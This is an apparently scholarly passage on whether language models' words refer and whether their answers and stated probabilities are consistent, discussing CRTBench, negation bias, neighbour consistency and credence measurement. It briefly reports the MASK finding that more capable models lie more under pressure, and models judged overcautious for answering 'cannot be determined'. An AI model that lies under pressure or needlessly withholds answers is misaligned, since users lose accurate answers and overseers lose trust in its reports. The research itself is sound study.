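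Chalmers weighs two conditions for what a mental state means, both discussed earlier for Othello-GPT, namely the information the state carries and how the system uses it. Information works well for perception but less well for thoughts about addition or democracy. Use works better for those thoughts but often leaves several interpretations open, as in the two cities example. Many theories now combine information and use.

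### The assumption of a shared language

Davidson noticed that the problem of interpretation also arises between speakers of the same language. They assume that they should interpret the same expressions in the same way, but he pointed out that this "does not indicate what justifies the assumption". We can call this assumption a shared semantic basis, if we take it to cover both the meanings of words and the rules for combining them. Without it, two people don't necessarily disagree when one says "Lyon is in Europe" and the other says "Lyon is not in Europe". Davidson held at the time that all understanding of other people's speech involves radical interpretation. He later gave up that claim, but the assumption still needs a justification.

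Lewis's work on convention suggests part of an answer. People can use a language to communicate only if they reliably interpret what someone says in the same way. When they communicate successfully, that is evidence that they share meanings. If you ask for the train to Lyon and end up in Lyon, you and the clerk probably mean the same thing by the name.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that we can take so much for granted with language models, which don't share our evolutionary or cultural history. But the models learned from text our culture produced, and people successfully use their directions, recipes and computer code every day. This is good evidence that the models use ordinary words in roughly the ordinary way, though they could use a few words differently without anyone noticing.

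It would be much harder to argue that models mean something completely alien. Davidson claimed that if we could never translate a supposed language, we would have no grounds for calling it a language. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* draws on his argument to question the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi's proposal that models build self-enclosed "worlds".

### The case that the answers mean nothing

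Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need a speaker's intentions to mean anything, and that models have no suitable intentions.

Hattangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they take her to be talking about that. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently. They extend the point to all words, since any set of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean the luggage space of a car in Britain, so a speaker has to select one set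 of conventions.

These intentions need not be conscious. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and she intends the animal as long as the animal concept leads her to speak. Hattangadi and Schoubye think a model has nothing comparable. It gives the letters "bat" the same numerical code whatever they mean, it learns only to predict tokens, and the same type of network can learn from protein sequences instead of English.

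The point about the code is the weakest. "Bat" has the same code each time it enters the model, but information then moves from earlier tokens to later ones. The internal activity after "He swung the bat" can therefore differ from the activity after "The cave was home to a bat", and it affects what the model writes next. A pattern of activity that leads the model to write about wings works somewhat like Sita's animal concept. Hattangadi and Schoubye could reply that the pattern represents only which words occur together, and then we would need to know what connects it to bats.

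Hattangadi and Schoubye explain the apparent meaning of chatbots' answers as a useful pretence. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot replies that a bat can, we read the reply as if a competent speaker had written it. We take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the reply relevant and true. They call this ersatz meaning, and they accept that we can learn from it. On their view, a consistency test would still be useful, because a failed test would warn a reader that at least one of the sentences, as she understands them, is false.

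### Borrowing reference from other people

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. They imagine a picnic where ants happen to trace a pattern in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", just as a text with the same words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this.

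Luke knows about Peano only from one false sentence he read. If a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and his message would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the name refers to Peano because Luke picked it up from a community whose use of it traces back to Peano. Likewise, people who can't tell elms from beeches still refer to beeches when they say "beech", because they rely on the word's history and on experts who can tell the trees apart.

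Now suppose that a model learned from the same false sentence and repeats it. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's "Peano" would refer to Peano if the model belongs to our linguistic community. The usual objection is that a model receives only strings of symbols, which don't determine what they refer to. They reply that these strings have histories of human use, and that Luke's words refer because of such a history even though he knows nothing about it. They don't claim to prove that the model belongs to our community, but they note that chatbots converse in ordinary ways, and they find none of the obvious objections especially convincing.

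One of those objections comes from Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, who held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as the previous speaker did. If you hear "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, you are no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps just a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, and they see no clear reason why a model couldn't have it. Hattangadi and Schoubye don't think a general intention is enough, because it wouldn't determine which kind of bat Sita meant.

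An externalist might avoid appealing to intentions by saying that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system has stored under it. Hattangadi and Schoubye object that the main source for "Muhammad" might be a famous boxer. A chatbot that told a customer named Muhammad his credit score would then be talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to relying on the training text alone. But the customer's message also helps cause the chatbot's reply, so an externalist can say that the name refers to the customer, who is the nearer source.

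*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that inherited histories can connect a model's words to earlier human uses, but finds that this leaves something about the model's reference "underdescribed". For example, the histories don't show whether the model can distinguish two people with the same name.

Mandelkern and Linzen also distinguish the claim that a model's words refer to things from the claim that the model itself does. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, similarly recommends judging models by theories of what gives words their meaning rather than theories of what gives mental states their content. If a model's words refer as the words in an atlas do, two of its answers can contradict each other without anyone believing either.

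### Meaning from relations between words

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) replies to the thought experiment behind Bender and Koller's claim that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. In it, an octopus eavesdrops on two people's conversation and learns to use their words correctly. It would still fail if asked to pick out a coconut, because it has never connected the word to a thing.

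Piantadosi and Hill think this assumes that meaning depends on reference. "Justice" is meaningful but doesn't refer to any obvious thing, and we understand "aphid-sized accordion" at once even though no such thing exists. Even "postage stamp" could apply to things nobody has thought of, such as stamps made of clear glass or stamps the size of a house. These share a role, since you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver it. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word gets its meaning mostly from how the concept behind it relates to other concepts. A model that connects stamps with letters, payment and delivery in the right ways already has part of the meaning.

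Piantadosi and Hill also explain how a model could pick up these relations from text. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity causes those movements. Similarly, people's concepts produced the text, so the text is evidence of how the concepts fit together. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models have everything people have. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and accept that the octopus lacks some of what we know about coconuts.

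Hattangadi and Schoubye object that structure alone does not fix the meaning of even a word like "and". A system that uses "and" correctly accepts "A and B" exactly when it accepts both A and B. But an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with high voltage for acceptance and low voltage for rejection, without joining two claims. The pattern amounts to "and" only if A and B already state something.

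The swapped reading keeps every relation between sentences, so conceptual roles that consist only of such relations don't fix whether "Lyon" refers to Lyon or to Geneva. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they don't claim that roles always fix reference. A consistency test depends most on "not", "and" and "in" having their usual roles, which experimenters can check from the answers.

### Søgaard's five positions

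Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate by whether a model's words have inferential meaning, which comes from their relations to other words, and whether they have referential meaning, which connects them to things.

| Position | Inferential meaning | Referential meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Reference through structure | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal picture matches the world |
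| Reference through history | Yes | Yes, because its words descend from human uses |
| Reference for chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback |

Bender and Koller, like Hattangadi and Schoubye, hold that models have only syntax. Piantadosi and Hill argue that models have inferential meaning only, while Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models' words can refer to things through the words' history. Søgaard had earlier argued that they can refer through structure. Patrick Butlin argues that among language models only chatbots can refer, because they learned partly from exchanges with people.

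Søgaard thinks that people who say "syntax only" probably mean "inference only". Since models can't just memorise their training text, they must have learned relations that carry over to new sentences. He also argues against the view that only chatbots can refer to things. On that view, if a model were already so good that training on human feedback changed nothing in it, it would refer to things after the training but not before, even though the two versions were identical.

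He concludes that models have both kinds of meaning, and that reference comes from both structure and history. Words for colours may get their reference mainly through structure, and proper names mainly through history. This seems sensible, because nothing about the structure of a name explains why "Peano" refers to Peano. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey, taken before the latest models arrived, in which about half of the language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

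These positions differ on what it means for two answers to contradict each other. If models have only syntax, the answers conflict only in our reading of them. If the words have inferential meaning, that is enough for the answers to exclude each other, but one of them is false about Lyon only if "Lyon" refers to the city.

### Whether different models share a structure

If different models arrange their concepts in the same way, this might support the assumption of a shared language. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that models are becoming more alike in how they represent data, even when some process images and others text. It suggests they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's idea of a more perfect reality behind appearances.

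Researchers compare two models by the patterns of similarity among items in each, because the hundredth number inside one model has no connection with the hundredth in the other. One method lists each item's nearest neighbours in each model and calculates the fraction that the lists share. If Lyon's ten nearest neighbours in one model include seven of its ten in another, the overlap is 0.7. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities among all the items at once.

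*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) found that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. The score two models would get by chance depends on how many numbers they use to represent each item. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 10-layer models have 100 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the larger models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

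To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items to measure the scores that arise by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the growth in CKA with model size largely disappeared after this correction, but the growth in neighbour overlap did not. Larger models' representations became more similar in which items were neighbours, without a comparable increase in similarity in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues call this more modest claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

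The dispute is unresolved. *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) argues that the correction can remove the growth in CKA because it adjusts a maximum taken over layers. If so, whether the whole pattern converges is still an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but asks what the models are converging towards.

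*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and found that untrained models resembled one another more (a CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones did (0.612). It concludes that training pushes representations apart and that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design. But CKA is one of the measures Gröger and colleagues found misleading without correction, so the result shows the risk of relying on raw scores more than it shows that training makes models less alike. Similarity was greatest in the early processing of the input and on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. So models can represent a question in similar ways and still reason differently about it.

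Shared structure also can't show that two models believe the same things. Both might place Lyon close to Grenoble and Marseille, while only one treats it as the capital of France.

Shared structure also can't fix what words refer to without further assumptions, though it can do a lot once we make them. Søgaard points out that researchers have matched words across languages without a dictionary, by lining up the patterns the words form. With only two cities, the distance between them doesn't tell us which is which, but with hundreds of cities at irregular distances, there may be only one way to match two maps. This works because we have already decided that distance on one map corresponds to distance on the other. But the swapped reading changes the relations along with the names, so every pattern stays the same. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman made a similar objection to Bertrand Russell's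 claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise argues that the convergence of models doesn't show that they represent a single reality unless we have a separate criterion for what their states represent.

### Three ways to read a contradiction

When a model's answers conflict, its words may have changed meaning, it may have made a mistake, or it may have had no belief about the matter. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs answers to other questions.

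Suppose a chatbot says that Tbilisi is in Georgia, that Georgia is in the United States, and that Tbilisi is not in the United States. These answers would contradict each other if "Georgia" had one meaning throughout, but nobody would read them that way. The chatbot consistently uses the word for two different places. In a conversation about the Caucasus, it will give Tbilisi as Georgia's capital, and in one about American states, it will give Atlanta. The earlier text makes clear which place is meant.

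If a chatbot says "Lyon is not in Europe" but otherwise uses "Europe" as we do, placing Madrid and Berlin there but not Tokyo, the word seems to have its normal meaning, and the answer is more likely to be a mistake. If the chatbot believes that Lyon is outside Europe, that belief should affect its other answers. It might tell someone travelling from Lyon to Berlin that she is about to enter Europe.

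Or the answer may vary with trivial changes to the question. It then wouldn't help us predict the answer to suppose that the chatbot means something different by "Europe" or that it has a settled false belief. Interpretationists would conclude that the chatbot has no settled belief on the matter, while someone who thinks belief requires an internal state would want to look inside the model before deciding.

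An interpreter determined to be charitable can remove any contradiction, for example by deciding that "Europe" means "Europe beyond France" in the third answer and nowhere else. If she did this every time, she would find everyone consistent and learn nothing about the speakers. If a tester finds conflicts in 20 of 100 groups of answers and then attributes 15 of them to changes of meaning, the rate of inconsistency falls from 20% to 5%, though the answers are the same. Davidson limits such reinterpretation by requiring a compositional theory, in which a special meaning for "Europe" has to work in every similar sentence, including the ones about Madrid.

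Charity also limits how much inconsistency an interpreter can find. If nearly all of a speaker's sentences seemed to contradict one another, the interpreter would conclude that she had misunderstood the language or that the speaker had no beliefs. Some of the consistency we find in any speaker, human or machine, therefore comes from how we interpret them. Experiments can still measure how much more consistent a model is than interpretation requires, and whether it is more or less consistent than people. For a fair test, testers should use a separate set of questions to work out what the model means by its words before they look for conflicts. They should also make the same allowances for people and models, since a reader who assumes that a friend misspoke may count the same slip against a chatbot.

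## Whether answers agree under rewording, negation and inference

Once testers have reason to think that a model means what we do by "Lyon", "France" and "not", they can ask it the same thing in several ways and see whether the answers conflict. If they ask "Is Lyon in France?", the paraphrase "Is Lyon a French city?" should get the same answer, and the negation "Is it false that Lyon is in France?" should get the opposite one. A model that answers yes to the first question should also answer yes to "Is Lyon in Europe?", but one that answers no could consistently give either answer. Testers can also replace a conditional with its contrapositive, which swaps the two halves and negates both. For example, "If a city is in France, it is in Europe" becomes "If a city is not in Europe, it is not in France". The two are true in exactly the same circumstances.

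Researchers usually ask each question in a fresh conversation, because an earlier answer in the same conversation may make later answers agree with it. Goldstein treats each conversation as a separate agent, so on that view a conflict between two conversations isn't a self-contradiction. But a user who asks only one of the questions still needs to know whether another wording would have produced the opposite answer.

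### Counting whole families

Suppose a family consists of five wordings of one question, and a model handles each wording consistently 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the model handles all five consistently in 0.95<sup>5</sup> of families, or about 77%. The figure would be 95% if the failures always fell in the same families, and 75% if no two failures ever fell in the same family. So a model that seems nearly perfect on each wording may contradict itself in about a quarter of families. With independent failures, it would need to be 99% consistent on each wording to handle all five consistently in 95% of families.

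Testers also have to decide whether consistent but false answers should pass. Early work mostly measured agreement. In 2021, ParaRel tested whether models completed reworded sentences with the same fact, and BeliefBank recorded a model's answers and looked for clashes among them. Hase and colleagues, also in 2021, adapted the Leap-of-Thought dataset to test whether models accept what follows from their other answers. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, used this dataset on GPT, Claude and Mistral models. If a model accepted that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird, but denied that a blackbird has wings, they counted a conflict. They found no clear trend, and Claude Instant 1.2 was more coherent than larger Claude models. They also had to discard 593 of the 1,289 groups of statements, many of them mislabelled or neither always true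 nor always false, because flawed statements can easily create contradictions that come from the test rather than the model.

### CRTBench

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) applies a stricter count to newer models. Its benchmark, CRTBench, has 350 families of five questions each. In one family, the original question states that the ground is wet if it is raining, and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. One of the other four versions replaces the conditional with its contrapositive. The other three ask whether it is "NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet", whether the ground is "not wet", and whether the ground is "made wet". Some families use other changes, such as turning a claim about all cats into a claim that no cat is an exception.

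The model must answer yes, no or "cannot be determined". Base accuracy is the share of original questions it answers correctly, and family consistency is the share of families in which it answers all five versions correctly. Each of the last four columns in the table gives the percentage of families in which the model answers both the original and that column's rewording correctly.

| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Contrapositive | Double negation | Single negation | Passive voice |
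|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
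| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini and o4-mini are almost equally accurate on the original questions, but GPT-5.4-mini fails on about 40% of families and o4-mini on about 3%. OpenAI designed o4-mini to reason before it answers, which GPT-5.4-mini doesn't do by default.

When GPT-5.4-mini failed on a family, it usually failed on only one rewording. It failed on 139 families, and its scores for the separate rewordings imply about 163 failures in total, so at least 115 of those families had only one failure. This looks more like trouble with particular kinds of sentence than ignorance of the subject.

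Gu and Chen conclude that logical changes cause the inconsistency and that superficial ones, such as a switch to the passive voice, do little harm. GPT-5.4-mini clearly fits this conclusion, since it scored 26 points lower on contrapositives than on passives. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse on passives than on contrapositives, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on passives than on single negations.

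Users can set how much GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini reason before answering. The high setting raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency by 25 points but left GPT-5.4's at 86.6%, because large gains and losses cancelled out. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on families with nested negations, from 84% to 98% on common fallacies about conditionals, and from 86% to 100% on basic propositional logic, but it fell from 92% to 20% on families about "all" and "some". Excluding those families, reasoning raised its consistency from 85.7% to 97.7%. Merely asking the models to think step by step had almost no effect.

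In the families about "all" and "some", GPT-5.4 with high reasoning answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions. Gu and Chen marked all 119 answers wrong and attribute them to excessive caution. Some of the caution might be defensible, since in modern logic "All unicorns are white" doesn't imply that a white unicorn exists. But the model answered "cannot be determined" to 38 of the 50 double negations and only 24 of the 50 original questions. So in at least 14 families it gave different answers to a question and its double negation, which is inconsistent whatever the right answer was.

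Gu and Chen ran these tests in April 2026, so the results don't cover the stronger models released since. They also generated the questions from templates, which produced wordings people rarely use, such as asking whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.

### Questions that invite a yes

One CRTBench negation, "Is the ground not wet?", is easy to read as "The ground is wet, isn't it?" A model that interprets it this way will answer yes and appear to contradict itself.

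Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, measured how much such wording matters. They gave 29 models short inferences, for example from "Savir is probably going to be at the party" to the conclusion that he might be there. They asked about the conclusion in two ways, "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?", and used a similar pair with "invalid" and "not valid". Taken literally, both questions in a pair have the same answer. The models were right 52.3% of the time with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% of the time with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, while its share of yes answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%.

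Hasan and colleagues suggest that the "not" forms can sound like requests for agreement, though they didn't test this explanation separately. Their figures for Sonnet fit it well. If we read "Is it not correct that...?" as "It's correct, isn't it?", right and wrong answers swap, and Sonnet's score becomes 82.5%. That is higher than both its score on the unambiguous questions and the 73% it would get by always saying yes. A charitable interpreter should conclude that Sonnet read the question differently rather than contradicting itself.

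Even the more charitable reading doesn't give every model a good score. Gemma 4 31B fell from 91.5% to 37.2%, so that reading would give it only 62.8%. Four small models scored slightly higher with "not" than without it.

Some models also lean towards one answer when the question contains no negation. The smallest Qwen 3 model accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences in plain affirmative questions, but rejected only 3% of the invalid ones. A model that always says yes will be consistent across paraphrases but contradict itself on every negation. Hasan and colleagues therefore calculate accuracy separately for questions where yes is correct and questions where no is correct, and report the lower of the two. Random guessing would score 50%, and only 9 of the 29 models beat that. The researchers turned reasoning off or down wherever they could, so the models may do better with more reasoning.

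Testers can avoid the ambiguity by asking about the opposite claim in positive words, such as "Is Lyon outside France?", but the answers may still conflict. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) reports that Qwen, Llama and Gemma models were less consistent about a claim and its opposite than about two paraphrases. An explicit "not" increased the conflict for Qwen and Llama but reduced it for Gemma, so difficulty with negation can't fully explain the conflict.

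### Skill at logic and settled belief

The CRTBench question about rain supplies all the information needed to answer it, so a model doesn't need any beliefs about the weather. It could answer equally well if the question used made-up words, such as "all blickets are daxes". Consistent answers to such puzzles are evidence that a model can reason, but a model that reasons well could work out each answer afresh without any settled view.

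Failures are equally hard to interpret. Another CRTBench family contains questions about whether cats are mammals, and one version puts three negations in front of the claim. Someone certain that cats are mammals could easily lose count of the negations. GPT-5.4 passed only half of the nested-negation families without reasoning and 94% with it. The most natural explanation is that the model had the information about cats even without reasoning but had trouble with the sentence.

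Testers could separate trouble with logic from unsettled beliefs by asking the same kinds of question about invented and real things. Suppose a model handles double negation correctly 98% of the time when the premises are about blickets, but only 80% of the time when the questions are about obscure French villages. The sentence form can't explain the difference, so unsettled beliefs about the villages are a better explanation. If the model scored 80% on both, it would probably be having trouble with the logic.

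Researchers can instead use tests that need hardly any logic. They can check whether a model correctly answers questions about related facts, or whether its original answer stays the same when the surrounding text changes.

### Neighbouring facts

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 facts from science, the arts, the social sciences and sport, and about eight related questions, or "neighbours", for each. For the fact that the mathematician Marcelo Viana was a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, a neighbour might concern the rest of his career.

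They asked the main question 30 times and each neighbour 10 times. They scored each fact by multiplying the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for its neighbours, and called this score neighbour-consistency belief. If a model is always right about the main fact, and right 90% and 40% of the time about two neighbours, its score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. If it always gets even one neighbour wrong, its score is zero.

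The researchers wanted to know whether this score reveals anything that repeating one question doesn't. In a pilot, they took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. In the Viana example, other agents in the conversation agree that the answer is Jacob Palis, and the model switches to that answer.

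In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues again used facts that the model had got right every time, and compared the 35% with the highest neighbour scores with the 35% with the lowest. These are the falls in accuracy under pressure from other agents:

| Model | High neighbour scores | Low neighbour scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% |
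| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

The falls were much smaller than in the pilot, but in all four models the facts with weaker neighbours were easier to dislodge. This fits Dies and colleagues' finding from probes that equally strong beliefs can differ in how well other beliefs support them. The gap didn't clearly shrink as the Qwen2.5 models grew from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Giving in to other agents is sometimes reasonable. A person who hears several colleagues name Palis has some reason to doubt her memory. She has much less reason to change her mind if they only mention true facts about Palis's career. Xu and colleagues tested that kind of pressure too. As they added more of these remarks, Qwen3's accuracy fell sharply on facts with weak neighbours but stayed fairly steady on the others.

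The score also requires answers to be correct, not just compatible with each other, so a model with a detailed and perfectly coherent false story about Viana would score badly. It is therefore safer to treat the score as a measure of how much a model knows about things related to a fact than as a measure of logical consistency.

Training can make a model less likely to change its answer under pressure. Xu and colleagues took 100 facts that Qwen2.5 had got wrong and taught them to it in three ways. Two ordinary methods raised its accuracy to 92.4% and 85.4%, but under pressure it averaged only 30.9% and 33.4%. A third method, which trained the model to give the same answer after various related and unrelated passages, reached 93.0% without pressure and 60.6% with it. So a model can learn to state a fact reliably and still change its answer under pressure. The third method's success also means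 that steady answers can come from training for steadiness, without the model having connected the fact to anything else it has learned.

### The same question after a neutral sentence

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested a gentler change. Before the question, they put a sentence on the same topic that didn't help answer it. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they told the model that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career.

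They sampled 30 answers to the original question and 30 to the same question with added sentences, then measured how far the two sets differed. A score of 1, which they call perfect cross-contextual consistency, means that the added sentences made no difference. A model would score low if it named the same EP every time in response to the original question but four different EPs when the sentences were added.

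The score helps predict which answers are correct, and it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. Wu and colleagues tested this on 16 models and six benchmarks using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.917 for simple arithmetic problems and 0.823 for short factual questions, but only 0.597 for high-school statistics. The models' stated confidence did little better than chance on any of the six benchmarks.

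Much of this information is available without the added sentences. Repeating the original question and counting how often the answers agree gave an AUROC of 0.861 for arithmetic, 0.792 for factual questions and 0.577 for statistics. The added sentences improved the AUROC by between 0.015 and 0.079, depending on the benchmark. They helped more with overconfidence. On the factual questions, the average gap between the score and the rate of correct answers fell from 0.393 to 0.166, because models often repeat a wrong answer until something in the context changes.

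Some wrong answers also stayed the same when the context changed. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions that models consistently got wrong, and suggest that the models share misconceptions about them. A mistake that persists across contexts looks more like a false belief than a guess does.

### When inconsistency means no belief

The MASK benchmark uses agreement between answers to decide whether a model has a belief. Ren and colleagues ask a neutral question three times, and if it is a yes-or-no question, they also ask two indirect questions about related details. If the answers disagree, they record no belief on the subject and don't count what the model says under pressure as a lie.

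They found that larger models pass these checks more often, and they take this as support for the view that researchers can study models' beliefs. The models they tested came out by early 2025. The result fits the view that beliefs become more settled as models grow, but larger models also know more and understand questions better, and either could help them pass. Five questions are also a fairly easy check, since a model could answer all of them consistently and still change its answers under the kind of pressure Xu and colleagues applied.

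Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to lie more often. Under the rule, some of this increase may arise because larger models have more beliefs to contradict.

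## Whether stated probabilities obey the rules of probability

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure a model is, and contradictory answers can come from coherent credences. To test coherence, researchers need a numerical credence for each proposition. They can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, or ask the model to state it.

### Credence from the next token

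Next-token probabilities apply to words, while credences apply to propositions. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, connect the two with what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They take the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent to it, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more". If this total is *a*, and the total for replies that dissent is *d*, the model's credence in p is

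*a* / (*a* + *d*).

Suppose a model asked whether Lyon is in France assigns probability 0.5 to "yes", 0.1 to other forms of assent, 0.2 to "no" and 0.2 to evasions such as "As an AI language model, I cannot address this". Its credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, because evasions are neither assent nor dissent and are left out. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that counting only "yes" and "no" may be good enough in practice, which gives 0.5/0.7, or 0.71.

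Credences defined this way can be incoherent, even though the next-token probabilities always add up to 1. They add up to 1 across the possible replies to one question, whereas coherence concerns replies to different questions. A model with a credence of 0.75 in "Lyon is in France" may therefore have a credence other than 0.25 in "Lyon is not in France". Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a demand of rationality that a model may fail to meet. They also say that their definition would not work for a model that had learned to lie.

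Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean it literally when they attribute credences to models, but doubt that current methods support those attributions well. They reject the same formula because a model may also reply "probably", "perhaps" or "unsure", and these replies express a view on the question just as "yes" and "no" do. If a model gives 0.08 to "yes", 0.02 to "no" and 0.9 to "unsure", the formula ignores the 0.9 and yields a credence of 0.8.

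Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out such replies. They want to ask whether a model that says "I am certain" really has a high credence, and counting those words as assent would partly settle the question in advance. This is a good reason to leave out "I am certain", but a less convincing one for leaving out "unsure", which may be the model's most direct expression of a middling credence.

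Keeling and Street also point out that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different probabilities. Anyone who proposes a formula that uses one wording needs a reason to prefer it to the other.

### Credence from a stated number

When a model replies "75%", the number is a probability for the claim rather than for a word. But the program samples that number at random, like any other output, so Keeling and Street think a single reply is a poor guide to the model's credence. Researchers can ask the question 100 times and see where the replies cluster, or repeatedly ask who directed *Fight Club* and count how often the model names Fincher.

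These counts depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.75 and "no" 0.25, or odds of 3 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds to 9 to 1, and "yes" rises to 0.9. Raising it to 2 takes the square root of the original odds, and "yes" falls to about 0.63. Changing the temperature presumably doesn't change what the model believes.

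Keeling and Street suggest sampling from the whole vocabulary at a temperature of 1, which is typical in training. They say that even then, we have no account of why the frequencies should match the model's credences. They conclude that models might have credences, but most of the ones researchers attribute to them might be wrong.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used both methods on one model, Qwen3.8-27B. The test had 160 items, each with three possible labels, of which exactly one applies. For example, one sentence may entail another, contradict it or do neither. For each label, the researchers asked the model whether it was true that the label applied and whether it was true that it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Their sum was off by 0.293 on average when the researchers read the probabilities from the next token, and by 0.122 when the model stated them.

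The errors also went in opposite directions. The next-token probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to about 0.74 on average, and in 196 of the 480 pairs the model rejected both. The stated probabilities added up to about 1.05, so the two methods can't both accurately measure a single credence. The next-token method also gave too little probability to "yes" when the question named the other two labels without using "not", so negation alone doesn't explain the shortfall. Li and colleagues turned reasoning off, and the results might improve with it on.

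They also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. It missed by only 0.064, though that was about five times what variation between repeated calls would produce. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Psychologists have found that people also tend to give three or more exhaustive possibilities a total probability of more than 1.

### Whether a model ought to be coherent

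A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether such norms of rationality also apply to language models, or whether models are like toasters, which aren't subject to them. They answer by considering what would make a model's internal states correct.

A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are a head chef when you aren't. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a pretrained model's states are not beliefs, because they are correct to the extent that they help it predict its training text. That text contradicts itself, so a model that has learned it well may give probabilities above 0.5 to both a claim and its negation without making a mistake. Even an accurate picture of the world inside the model would count as correct only because it helped with prediction.

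They think further training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, the model's states can acquire the function of being true and so can be beliefs. The same may hold for a model trained on text that its makers chose for its truth, or for one connected to the world through a camera. On their view, coherence norms apply to such models as they do to us.

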